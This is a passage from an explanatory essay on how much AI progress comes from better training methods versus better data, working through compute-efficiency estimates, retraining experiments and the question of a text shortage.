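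Part of the disagreement is about what counts as data. Patel treats reinforcement learning as a way of making data, so he would count o3's gain over GPT-4o as a gain from data. Someone who treats it as a training method would count the same gain as algorithmic progress. Most of the 2026 Claude models used modest compute, which fits both accounts, because better data and better methods can each improve a model without more compute.

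Ho and colleagues estimate in two stages how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given ability. They first place models and tests on a single scale with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, and α sets how quickly the score rises as ability increases. Once fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models, the formula can be used to compare models that were never scored on the same test.

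The second stage relates ability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k sets how much ability a model gains from more compute, and b covers everything else. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points of ability. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

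e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This is the source of the estimate that models need about six times less compute each year. That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction, mainly because the three Llama generations give different values of k.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much of the progress came from efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 points a year. Adding the 0.30 points from rising efficiency gives 0.57, close to the 0.55 points a year that the leading models gained over the whole period. On these estimates, efficiency contributed slightly more than compute, which modestly supports Kaplan's claim.

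But b combines the effects of methods and data. The models in each Llama generation share algorithms and data, so comparing them isolates only the effect of compute. If a later developer trains on better text, b rises just as it would with a better algorithm. This is why Forethought suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data.

Other estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists three that imply the compute needed falls by a factor of about three or four a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models released from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. Comparisons of individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would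 imply a 244-million-fold improvement if that rate continued for a year.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that AI models become ten times more efficient each year. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce this gain. DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data explains part of the gain. The rest may come from a few methods that save more compute in larger training runs, so their measured benefit grew as developers scaled up.

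### Experiments on methods and data

A direct way to separate the causes is to retrain models while changing one thing at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, all the changes they tested combined to improve efficiency only 7.9-fold.

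The switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer became much more valuable with more compute. When the researchers extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, the switch was worth a factor of 352. Moving to the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters was worth another 3.7, and the remaining changes together 2.6. The combined factor is about 3,360, leaving a factor of 6.5 that could come from better data or from other methods. The researchers did no experiments on datasets, and their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers an enormous range.

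In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) examined a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Every contestant uses the same data, so better data can't explain any of the improvement. Since GPT-2 in 2019, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or roughly 30 over seven years.

Gundlach used modern copies of GPT-2 to estimate the effect of data. The smallest matched the original's score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, with under 10 billion tokens instead of an estimated 100 billion. Gundlach attributes a factor of only two to four to better text. The rest came from training on each page once instead of about ten times and choosing a more suitable amount of text.

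In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two. With 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

| Study | Period | Gain from methods | Gain from data |
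|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 3,360× | up to about 3×, from other research |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | about 30× | 2–4× for quality, about 10× with better use of text |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 3.7× | 12× |

The results differ partly because the studies start at different points. The transformer appeared in 2017, so a comparison that starts in 2012 includes the largest improvement in methods and one that starts in 2019 leaves it out. Patel and Han also used a small amount of compute and ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Datasets filtered for educational pages may resemble such tests. The Pile, a varied collection with scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText, perhaps because little in it helps with everyday questions.

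Patel and Han warn against concluding that methods mattered little. Many improvements since 2019 let developers train much larger models without the process becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment with small models can't measure that benefit. Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text.

The factor of 12 is also weak evidence of how much text developers need. Under the Chinchilla rule, 10^19 FLOP is enough compute to train on about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so none of the datasets was too small for a typical run. Most of the newer datasets were selected from the same Common Crawl archive, which means the gain came mainly from choosing better pages rather than from having more of them.

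### Why data and methods are hard to separate

Suppose two developers each have the same 10 trillion tokens of web text and enough compute to train on 1 trillion. The first chooses pages at random, while the second writes a program that recognises clear, informative pages and keeps the best tenth. The second matches the first's results with a third of the compute.

Because the filter is a new program, one researcher could record a threefold improvement in methods. Another could train the same model on both selections and record a threefold improvement in data. Both would be right, but multiplying their results would count the same gain twice.

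Gains from data and methods can also overlap, so the share credited to data depends on which change is counted first. Patel and Han's separate gains of 12 for data and 3.7 for the recipe would multiply to about 44, but moving from the 2019 recipe and dataset to the 2025 versions of both gave a gain of only about 15. If each separate gain starts from the 2019 baseline, changing the data first gives a factor of 12 and leaves about 1.25 for the recipe. Changing the recipe first gives 3.7 and leaves about 4 for data. Noise in the tests may explain some of the overlap.

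Some methods work only if developers have enough data. The Chinchilla ratio, published in 2022, was a discovery about training, but developers benefited from it by training smaller models on more text. A company that had already used all its text could have read the paper and gained much less.

Whether an improvement needs anything new from people matters more to the question of a shortage. Filtering existing text requires no new writing, but collecting expert demonstrations does. However, developers can't keep gaining from filtering indefinitely. Keeping the best tenth of 10 trillion tokens leaves 1 trillion, and doing it again leaves only 100 billion, which the developer would have to repeat many times in training.

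If Patel and Han are right that better data drove most of the progress in pre-training, a shortage of data is a bigger threat to future progress. They say progress could stall if synthetic data helps only a little, though they have no particular reason to expect that. They also note that AI systems could soon test filters and mixtures of text automatically, which might speed up improvements in data.

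### What continued progress can show

AI has kept improving since 2024, contrary to the claim that a shortage of text would soon stop it. The leading models improved faster after April 2024 than before, and OpenAI's pre-training loss fell faster in 2026 than in any of the previous three years.

More text might still have made a difference. Ho and colleagues found a pace of 0.69 points a year, which is what we would see if reinforcement learning had added 0.34 points to the earlier pace of 0.35 and the supply of text had no effect. We would see the same pace if reinforcement learning had added 0.45 points and a shortage of text had taken away 0.11. In the second case, the shortage would have reduced progress by about a seventh, and we couldn't detect this from the trend.

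A developer could measure the effect of more data directly by training two models with the same methods and compute, but giving one more fresh text of the same quality. No leading company has published such a test on its largest models, so the best substitute is evidence from what developers say and buy. Paino's statement that data limited GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's purchase of millions of books both suggest that more good text was still worth having, even as other methods kept improving AI.
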